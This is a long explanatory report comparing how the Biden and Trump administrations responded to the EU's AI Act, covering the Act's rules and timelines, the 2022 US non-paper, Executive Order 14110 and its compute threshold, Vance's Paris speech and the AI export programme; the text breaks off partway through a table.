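# How the Biden and Trump administrations responded to the European Union's AI rules

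## What the EU's AI rules require and how Washington can respond

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's binding regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages until August 2028. Under Joe Biden, president until January 2025, the US government worked with the Commission on shared terms and standards for AI while privately lobbying against parts of the draft. Under his successor, Donald Trump, the government has publicly attacked European regulation, promoted exports of American AI and used trade pressure against EU digital law. But in 2026 it also set up voluntary domestic oversight of the most advanced models.

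The law concerns the American government because it applies to American companies. Article 2 of the Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on them. A company that sells nothing in the EU can also fall under the Act if people there use its system's output. The article exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

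Most of the leading providers are American. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 recorded 40 American foundation models (roughly, general-purpose ones) and 3 European ones, and American chatbots draw more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Nagrath (2026) collects these figures from other organisations in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank critical of the Act. Her conclusion that the Act burdens American firms disproportionately is contested, but the figures do not depend on it. The big companies are adapting to the law. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, Google and Meta have promised watermarking tools, and Microsoft is changing its internal governance.

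### The structure of the Act

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, with stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. It bans the uses it considers most harmful. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these include systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or unfairly score them in ways that threaten their rights.

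High-risk systems are legal but face the strictest requirements. One group is stand-alone systems in sensitive fields; the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The other is AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, and must show they have done so before selling.

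Transparency duties apply to a much wider range of products. Chatbots must tell users they are not dealing with a human. Companies must label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter because they have too many uses to be classified by use. Every provider of such a model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers have more duties if the model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. According to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land (2025), the law presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The Commission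 can also designate models itself. Nagrath reports that of the 12 developers that have probably exceeded this threshold, 7 are American and 1 is European.

Those developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks that concern the European Commission are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. To show that it complies, a provider may sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document that explains how to meet these duties. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

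The maximum fine depends on the breach. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the limits from the consolidated text: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by companies, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. For large companies, the higher figure applies. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a separate limit for providers of general-purpose models: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine these providers for an intentional or negligent breach, or for refusing to hand over information or give access to a model. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its answer before deciding, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

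Fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models are capped at 3% of revenue, not the 7% that American critics often quote. That is still a lot of money for a diversified company, because the percentage applies to all its revenue, including revenue from outside AI. Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $281.7 billion, so its maximum fine on that basis would be about $8.5 billion.

### What applies in December 2026

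The EU postponed parts of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital law. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, and the part on AI became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems would have taken effect. The table shows the dates now in force.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
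|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | None on the date |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None on the date |
| Commission enforcement against providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | None on the date |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks on systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
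| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | None on the date |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later than planned |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later than planned |

The original proposal made the delay for high-risk systems depend on whether technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. Whether American pressure also played a part is disputed.

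Besides changing dates, the Omnibus moved industrial machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law and softened the duty to train staff in AI. It also added the two bans in the table. They apply to purpose-built "nudification" apps, and also to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

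More importantly for American AI companies, the duties for general-purpose models and the Commission's powers to enforce them kept their original dates. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, the unit in charge of these models, has been able to demand documents, test a model and order a provider to correct a problem, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

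The AI Office may not be able to make full use of these powers. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus also made the office responsible for supervising AI inside the largest online platforms and most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. For these products, a company like Google therefore deals mainly with the AI Office in Brussels and less with the authorities of the 27 member states.

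### Four EU laws that American statements run together

The AI Act is one of at least four separate laws that American politicians often group together as "EU digital rules." These laws differ in what they regulate and how much they can cost.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act on illegal material and the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create, with fines of up to 6%. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses market power by regulating how a handful of very large companies, including Apple and Google, treat competitors and business customers. Its fines reach 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches.

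The AI Act leaves in place the GDPR and the DSA's rules on when an online service is liable for what its users post. So complaints about censorship on social media are usually about the DSA, and if the EU relaxed that law, the AI Act would still require OpenAI to document its models.

The AI Act and the DSA can overlap, however. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexually explicit manipulated images, some possibly showing children, appeared there. The investigation concerned X's AI tool Grok, but the Commission used the DSA, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned systems that produce such images, so a similar case could now fall under both laws. For AI inside a very large platform, the Omnibus makes the risk assessment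 under the DSA the starting point and requires authorities to take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. An American official who treats the two laws as one is wrong about the legal text, though the practical difference has become smaller for a company like X.

### What an American administration can do

An American administration cannot change the AI Act, but it can try to influence the people who write and apply the law, or change US policy. The Commission cannot amend the Act on its own either, because amendments need the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the member governments sit. The Omnibus took eight months to pass, even with a pressing deadline.

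Washington's mildest option is a joint statement with the EU. The Biden administration mainly used the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) for this, where American and EU ministers coordinated policy from 2021. Such statements are not binding, and a new administration does not have to cancel them because they lose their effect once one side stops attending.

An administration can also comment on a draft, often in a non-paper, an unofficial diplomatic document that sets out a government's views without committing it to them. This works only while the text can still be changed. If European legislators accept a suggestion, it becomes part of EU law, and a later president who disagrees with it cannot withdraw it.

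An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies. It does not bind the Commission or European regulators, but a president can use one to move American policy towards the European rules or away from them. Presidents can issue and revoke these orders quickly. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office, less than fifteen months later.

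Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 can do more damage. It lets the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, investigate a foreign practice with or without a request from a company. The office asks the foreign government for consultations, collects public comments and normally has twelve months to decide whether the practice burdens American commerce and is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. If so, the United States can impose tariffs, other import restrictions, or fees and limits on foreign services. A practice can count as "unreasonable" without breaking any trade agreement, which matters for the AI Act because its text treats American and European companies alike.

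Section 301 measures are legally easy to end, but some have outlasted the administration that imposed them. The Trade Representative can modify or withdraw them, and they lapse after four years unless an industry that benefits asks for them to continue. The first Trump administration announced tariffs on French goods over France's digital services tax, but the government never collected them, and the Biden administration dropped the case in 2021 after a deal on international taxation. By contrast, Biden kept the tariffs Trump placed on Chinese goods in 2018 and raised some of them. Once domestic producers rely on a tariff and the other side has retaliated, lifting it meets political opposition that revoking an executive order usually does not.

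### Main events, 2021 to 2026

The dates of the AI Act's passage up to July 2024 follow European Sources Online, a database of EU documents.

- 21 April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 15 June 2021: The US and the EU launch the TTC.
- October 2022: The Biden administration sends European officials a non-paper on the draft Act.
- 1 December 2022: The TTC publishes a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management.
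- 6 December 2022: The Council adopts its position on the Act.
- 14 June 2023: The Parliament adopts its position.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 9 December 2023: Parliament and Council reach a political agreement on the Act.
- 13 March 2024: The Parliament approves the Act; the Council follows on 21 May.
- 1 August 2024: The Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.
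- 2 February 2025: The Act's first bans take effect.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance criticises European AI regulation in a speech in Paris.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.
- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 2 August 2025: The duties for general-purpose models take effect.
- 21 August 2025: The US and the EU issue a joint statement on trade that also covers digital trade barriers.
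- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus.
- During 2026: The Trump administration sets up voluntary oversight of the most advanced American models.
- January 2026: The Commission opens a DSA investigation into X over Grok.
- 16 June 2026: The Parliament approves the AI part of the Digital Omnibus; the Council follows on 29 June.
- 27 July 2026: The AI part of the Digital Omnibus enters into force.
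- 2 August 2026: The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin.
- 2 December 2026: The bans on AI for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material take effect.

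## The Biden administration: joint standards work and private objections

The Biden administration, which did not propose an American version of the AI Act, argued that the US and the EU could keep different laws and still agree on definitions, tests and technical standards. Suppose an American company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the US and the EU define "bias" the same way and accept the same method of measuring it, the company can test its software once and use the result in both markets, even if only one of them requires the test by law.

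Technical standards carry legal weight in the EU. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the requirements if it follows officially recognised European standards. American companies therefore benefit if those standards resemble international ones that American engineers helped to write. If European bodies write standards that differ from the international ones, they can keep foreign products out even though the law applies equally to everyone.

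Washington and Brussels also hoped that other governments would adopt methods that two democracies had already agreed on. After the TTC's third meeting, in December 2022, the White House (2022) said that the joint work on AI would "lower barriers to trade" and protect human rights. The work didn't need a vote in Congress, which had passed no general law on AI.

### The Joint Roadmap

The plan for this work was the Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), dated 1 December. It had three lines of work, with a group of experts for each:

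- The first group would agree on the meaning of terms such as "risk", "bias" and "robustness".
- The second would cooperate on international standards and build a public online hub of methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy.
- The third would track AI risks, partly from data on real incidents, and develop tests that both sides could use.

The plan set short-term and longer-term aims but gave no deadlines. In the short term, the experts would compare the terms in existing American and European documents, survey international standards, and decide how to select tools for the hub and how to track risks. In the longer term, they would agree on shared definitions, add tools to the hub, create benchmarks and forecast future risks.

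The main American contribution was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST designed it to be compatible with different laws, so a company could use it to prepare for European legal requirements or just to follow good practice.

The two governments acknowledged that they might differ on who should assess risks, on whether companies should have a legal duty to manage them, and on the balance "between regulatory and voluntary measures". They also wrote that the hub would not constrain either side's regulation. These are big exceptions, because a company's costs under the AI Act depend largely on who has to do what. The ministers in the TTC could not have settled such questions anyway, since they had no power to bind Congress or the European Parliament.

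The TTC held its sixth and last ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The table compares the roadmap with the results announced by then. It draws on the USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), from the fourth meeting, and the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), from the sixth.

| Planned in December 2022 | Position in April 2024 |
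|---|---|
| Three expert groups | Launched by May 2023 |
| Shared terms | First list in May 2023, second edition in April 2024 |
| Cooperation on AI standards | A map of each side's involvement in standards work; no joint AI standard announced |
| Public hub of measurement methods | No completion announced |
| Tracker of AI risks | Promised again in May 2023 as a "catalogue"; no completion announced |
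| Shared tests | The EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within NIST, agreed to begin a dialogue on topics including benchmarks |

The list of terms was the most concrete result. According to the Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, the first edition defined 65 terms, and the second added 13 and amended 24. Both sides accepted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an "AI system", and the AI Act's final definition is nearly the same. The two sides did converge here, although on a definition the OECD had drafted. The experts also saw the lack of comments on 24 of the original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. This seems generous, since they received only 34 contributions in all and people may not have cared about those terms.

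The TTC did better on standards outside AI. It helped bring about a common international standard for charging heavy electric vehicles, and the two sides displayed the plug at their 2023 meeting. AI standards are harder to agree on because experts still disagree about how to measure qualities such as bias, and because how accurate a system needs to be depends on where it is used.

### Was the TTC worth the effort?

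The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) disappointed many observers. *The Trade and Technology Council RIP* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reported complaints from business and civil society that the council was "long on plans and short on results". Erik Brattberg, in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, judged that it had mostly failed to produce anything groundbreaking, though he valued it as a bridge between senior officials on each side. The main European and American business federations wanted practical progress, for example on the procedures for showing that a product meets the rules. According to Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council still has some convincing to do*, the TTC had left aside market access and dispute settlement.

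The council's defenders reply that its purpose was technical groundwork. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, argues in *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* that a shared vocabulary improves cooperation on AI regulation. A European Parliament briefing summarised by European Sources Online found that most observers saw some value in the forum, though how much depended on what they had expected.

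The defenders are right that the TTC shouldn't be faulted for producing no binding rules. But after sixteen months the ministers could announce neither the hub nor the risk tracker, which were the kind of groundwork the defenders have in mind. The promised benefit to trade also remained hypothetical. A common definition of "bias" may help a company understand a European requirement, but it won't reduce the company's testing until both sides accept the same test.

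This kind of groundwork also takes years to produce results, and the next president had no obligation to continue it. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, seems to have seen the problem. At the TTC's fifth meeting, in January 2024, she urged businesses and civil society groups to "demand" that the next administration keep the council.

### The 2022 non-paper

While the experts were preparing the roadmap, American officials were trying to change the AI Act. In October 2022 they sent European governments comments on the latest draft, which the Czech government had prepared as chair of the Council. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) published the comments on 24 October, less than six weeks before the roadmap.

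The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* praises the EU's "thoughtful architecture" and then politely asks for a long series of changes. It asks for a narrower definition of AI because the draft still covered programs in which people write every rule by hand. It offers the definition in existing American rules on federal use of AI as a model, but that definition is not obviously narrower. Part of it covers any software that solves tasks requiring human-like planning, which a program with hand-written rules can sometimes do.

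They also objected to the way the draft identified high-risk systems. The EU listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment. The Americans wanted regulators to assess each system individually, considering possible threats, the system's weaknesses, and the likelihood and severity of any harm. Companies would be able to appeal against a high-risk label. Individual assessment can distinguish between systems in the same field that carry very different risks, such as a program that puts CVs in date order and one that rejects applicants. But with a list, companies know in advance which rules apply, whereas individual assessment takes time and expertise that small firms may not have. In the final Act, the EU kept its list but allowed providers to document why a listed system does not pose a significant risk.

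The most consequential request concerned general-purpose AI. The draft required providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI. The officials called this "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a provider may not know what its customers do with the system. They also wanted to delete any duty to share trade secrets with those customers.

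They had a point, since a company that supplies a language model cannot assess the risks of a recruitment tool it has never seen. But the company that builds the tool usually cannot inspect the model's training data or repair the model. The final Act makes the builder of a high-risk system responsible for that system and gives the model's provider separate duties.

The officials wanted European standards bodies to be free to adopt American-written standards in whole or in part. They asked the EU to delete or define "digital sovereignty" as a goal of standard-setting, because it might be used to exclude foreign products. They also sought a role for "like-minded" countries in the work of the AI Board, the body of national authorities that advises on the Act, but the final Act does not give the United States a seat on it. These requests fit the roadmap's approach.

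Some of the objections concerned law enforcement and security more than companies. The officials feared that the Act would force American agencies to reveal sensitive methods when they worked with European police or border authorities, and warned that many agencies would probably stop sharing information. They also asked for the Act to allow biometric identification against a "credible" threat, where the draft required a "specific" one.

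The officials warned that goods would reach the European market late unless the organisations that certify high-risk products had enough time to prepare. This warning looks more justified in hindsight, since the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, citing similar delays.

The officials wrote in the non-paper that many of their comments came from a worry that the Act might restrict cooperation with the EU. But the request on general-purpose AI also served American business. Luca Bertuzzi pointed out, in an article republished by the think tank CEPA, that the leading providers were large American companies such as Microsoft. It is unclear from the text alone how much of the request came from principle and how much from commercial interest. Bertuzzi also found that some of Washington's concerns had support in Europe.

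### The 2023 State Department analysis

OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after the non-paper became public, and the European Parliament responded by adding rules for generative AI to its version of the Act. The State Department analysed that version and sent European officials its objections, with line-by-line edits to some provisions. Bloomberg revealed the analysis in October 2023 in *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*.

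American officials warned that large firms could afford to comply while smaller ones would suffer. They called some of the terms in the Parliament's rules "vague or undefined" and expected jobs and investment to move elsewhere. They also thought the Parliament focused too much on how companies develop models, and wanted the rules to concentrate on the risks of using them.

The argument about small firms is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with 20 employees may need much the same legal advice and paperwork as one with 20,000. TNW's *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023) cites a similar concern from leaders of some of Europe's biggest companies, who said in a letter that June that the draft would endanger the continent's competitiveness. Their opposition slightly weakens the claim that the law favoured big companies.

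The argument is weaker for the final Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission estimates that training a model large enough to fall under those rules costs tens of millions of euros, which few small firms can spend. The argument applies better to small companies that build high-risk products on someone else's model.

Bloomberg also reported that Washington was sending mixed messages. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had objected to several of the Parliament's proposals while in Sweden at the end of May 2023, around the time the TTC met there and published its 65 terms. But some American officials were becoming more supportive of mandatory rules as experts warned about the harm AI could do. The administration adopted a mandatory rule of its own a few weeks later.

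### Executive Order 14110 and its compute threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it set tasks for federal agencies, such as writing safety guidelines. Under the order, the Commerce Department also had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security if misused (Federal Register, 2023).

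The companies had to report their training plans and how they protected that work against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and how they protected the weights. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Until NIST issued guidance, these results had to include any tests on biological weapons, hacking, the manipulation of events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

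Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had a sufficiently fast internal network. At that speed, a cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and a little over a day to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

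A general-purpose language model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at five times the EU threshold, so the AI Act presumes that it carries systemic risk and places extra duties on its provider. The model is at half the general American threshold, so the order did not require a report on it. If the developer had trained it mainly on DNA sequences, however, it would have been at 500 times the American threshold for biological data.

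No company had to meet both sets of requirements at once, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August. The Commerce Department could change the American number, and the European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to update the European one when technical progress makes this necessary. The European number is still 10²⁵ in the text in force since 27 July 2026.

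The tenfold difference between the thresholds mattered less than the difference in the rules that applied above them. Under the American order, a company had to tell the government what it was doing and what its tests had found. The reporting provisions neither required the company to make the model safer nor gave the government power to keep it off the market, whereas the AI Act does both.

Even so, Biden's order brought American policy closer to the European approach than the State Department's objections suggest. That same month, the public learned that American officials were criticising the Parliament for regulating how companies develop models. But the order also looked at development, since it decided which companies had to report by how much computing power they used to train a model.

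The order's legal basis was disputed. Without a new law from Congress, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that he went beyond the law because earlier presidents had used it for physical shortages and production crises. The best defence is that the law also allows the government to collect information from industry, which is mainly what the order demanded. That defence would have been much harder to make for duties like the AI Act's, so an administration could not have gone much further under this law without Congress.

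### The Council of Europe convention

On 5 September 2024, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The treaty aims to make the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

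The negotiators had argued over what the law should demand of private companies, the same question that divided the two sides on the AI Act. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. They wanted it to cover a country's companies only if that country opted in, while the EU wanted it to cover them unless the country opted out. Under the American proposal, a government that did nothing would leave its companies outside the treaty.

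Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private companies but can decide how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, according to the declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The United States has not ratified the treaty, so it is not obliged to apply it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and in October was still the only party to have done so. The treaty is not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states.

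## The Trump administration: rejecting European regulation and exporting American AI

Biden's officials tried to bring American and European AI policy closer together. Trump's officials think the European approach is a mistake, and they want other countries to buy American AI and regulate it lightly.

Part of their case is that legislators who write detailed rules early are partly guessing, because nobody knows yet which uses of a new technology will matter most or cause the most harm. If they guess wrong, start-ups may drop useful products, and nobody can measure that loss. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies release products without asking first and governments deal with harms as they appear. The AI Act's history gives this argument some support, since the EU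 had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations and later postponed the high-risk rules. But the argument is weaker for harms that are severe and hard to reverse, because regulators can't let those happen first and then learn from them.

The administration also objects to foreign governments regulating American companies. Americans can't vote out the European Commission, yet its decisions can change the products they use, because a company with one model worldwide may apply the strictest rules everywhere. But every country applies its laws to products sold there, and Washington also regulates well beyond its own borders. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), American chip restrictions reach data centres in other countries that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The administration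 justifies this on national security grounds, so it can't consistently object to the EU's rules just because they reach abroad, and has to dispute the EU's reasons for them.

Finally, the administration expects that the country whose technology others adopt will set the standards. If a hospital builds its software on American chips and models, its engineers learn American tools and its suppliers test their products by American methods. Switching to Chinese technology later would be expensive. This is plausible, but standards can also spread through regulation. Many countries have copied the GDPR, although European companies make little of the software it governs.

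### The orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as one of many revocations in Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias".

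The revocation ended Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models. The department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, so no reporting duty remained. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws, Trump later called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is an exaggeration, since the reporting duty applied to very few companies and did not stop them from releasing anything.

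Much of what federal agencies had done under Biden's order survived at first. Trump told his advisers to review that work and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, still required agencies to have chief AI officers and to take precautions with high-impact uses.

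NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also remained in place, because NIST had published it nine months before Biden's order. The Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A separate Biden order on data centres for AI remained in force until July 2025.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign leaders on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had been the subject of the first such summit in 2023. According to the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he had four priorities:

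- American AI should remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States should be the partner other countries choose.
- Governments should avoid "excessive regulation", which could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI should be free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive.

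Vance said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, because such rules might protect them from competitors. Near the end he added that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", but he named no risk from AI systems that he wanted governments to test for or prevent. The dangers he did describe came from authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence.

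He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". But he said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Press accounts differ on which European laws Vance attacked. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) includes the AI Act, while VOA mentions only the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. The transcript supports VOA's account. Vance criticised the Digital Services Act for its rules on removing content and policing "so-called misinformation", and the GDPR for its costs to smaller firms, some of which had blocked European users to avoid it. He never named the AI Act or criticised any of its provisions, though he probably had it in mind when he asked for international rules that foster AI and don't strangle it. The Biden administration's non-paper of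 2022 was much politer and much more specific.

The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain. According to DW, 60 nations backed the text, including France, Germany, India and China. It called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent" and created no legal duties, so the refusal was mainly symbolic. The Biden administration had signed the equivalent declaration in 2023.

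Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the AI Act at the same summit. She argued that AI has to be safe and needs people's confidence, and that the Act gives 450 million people one set of rules instead of 27 national ones. She may not have been replying to Vance, since she spoke "earlier Tuesday", according to the press report reposted as Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*.

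Without the Act, American companies might face a different AI law in each member state, which is a good answer to the complaint about costs. Trump made much the same argument at home in December 2025, when he objected to companies having to follow up to 50 different state laws.

Von der Leyen also conceded part of the American argument by promising to cut red tape. *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) appears to attribute that promise to Vance in its headline, but the promise is not in the transcript of his speech.

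### The Code of Practice

The administration next targeted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts were drafting for the Commission. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft. Critics of the draft, including Google and Meta, thought it went beyond the Act's requirements and objected, among other things, to the testing of models by outside experts.

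The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. By early August most of the leading American developers had signed:

| Company | Decision by August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed the whole code |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
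| Meta | Refused to sign |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and Meta must do so for all its duties under the Act.

The code went ahead despite the American letter, and most of the companies the letter was supposed to help signed the code. They may not have liked it, but they had to comply with the Act anyway, and signing could count in their favour if the Commission ever fined them. Meta, one of the biggest companies, refused to sign, which fits badly with Vance's suspicion that big companies want safety rules to keep competitors out.

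### The AI Action Plan

In his January order, Trump had asked for an action plan within 180 days, and the administration published it on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies and does not legally bind companies or foreign governments.

The international part of the plan is mostly about China. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, proposes turning America's lead in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance". The aim is for allies to build on American technology, according to the text annotated by the think tank CNAS (2025).

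Officials complained that international bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct". R Street's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* quotes the recommendation that agencies use America's position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Officials did not propose leaving them.

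The plan doesn't mention the European Union or the AI Act. It quotes Vance's Paris speech, but only to argue for cutting regulation in the United States. The plan also calls for the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The EU wants developers to assess the same risks.

### What the export package contains

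On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. The administration wanted groups of companies to offer a "full-stack" package, meaning everything a foreign customer needs to run AI, from chips to finished applications.

The detailed rules came in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must cover five layers:

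| Layer | What it includes | Main condition on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51% American content by value satisfies the test of American content |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling | No supplier from a "country of concern", such as China |
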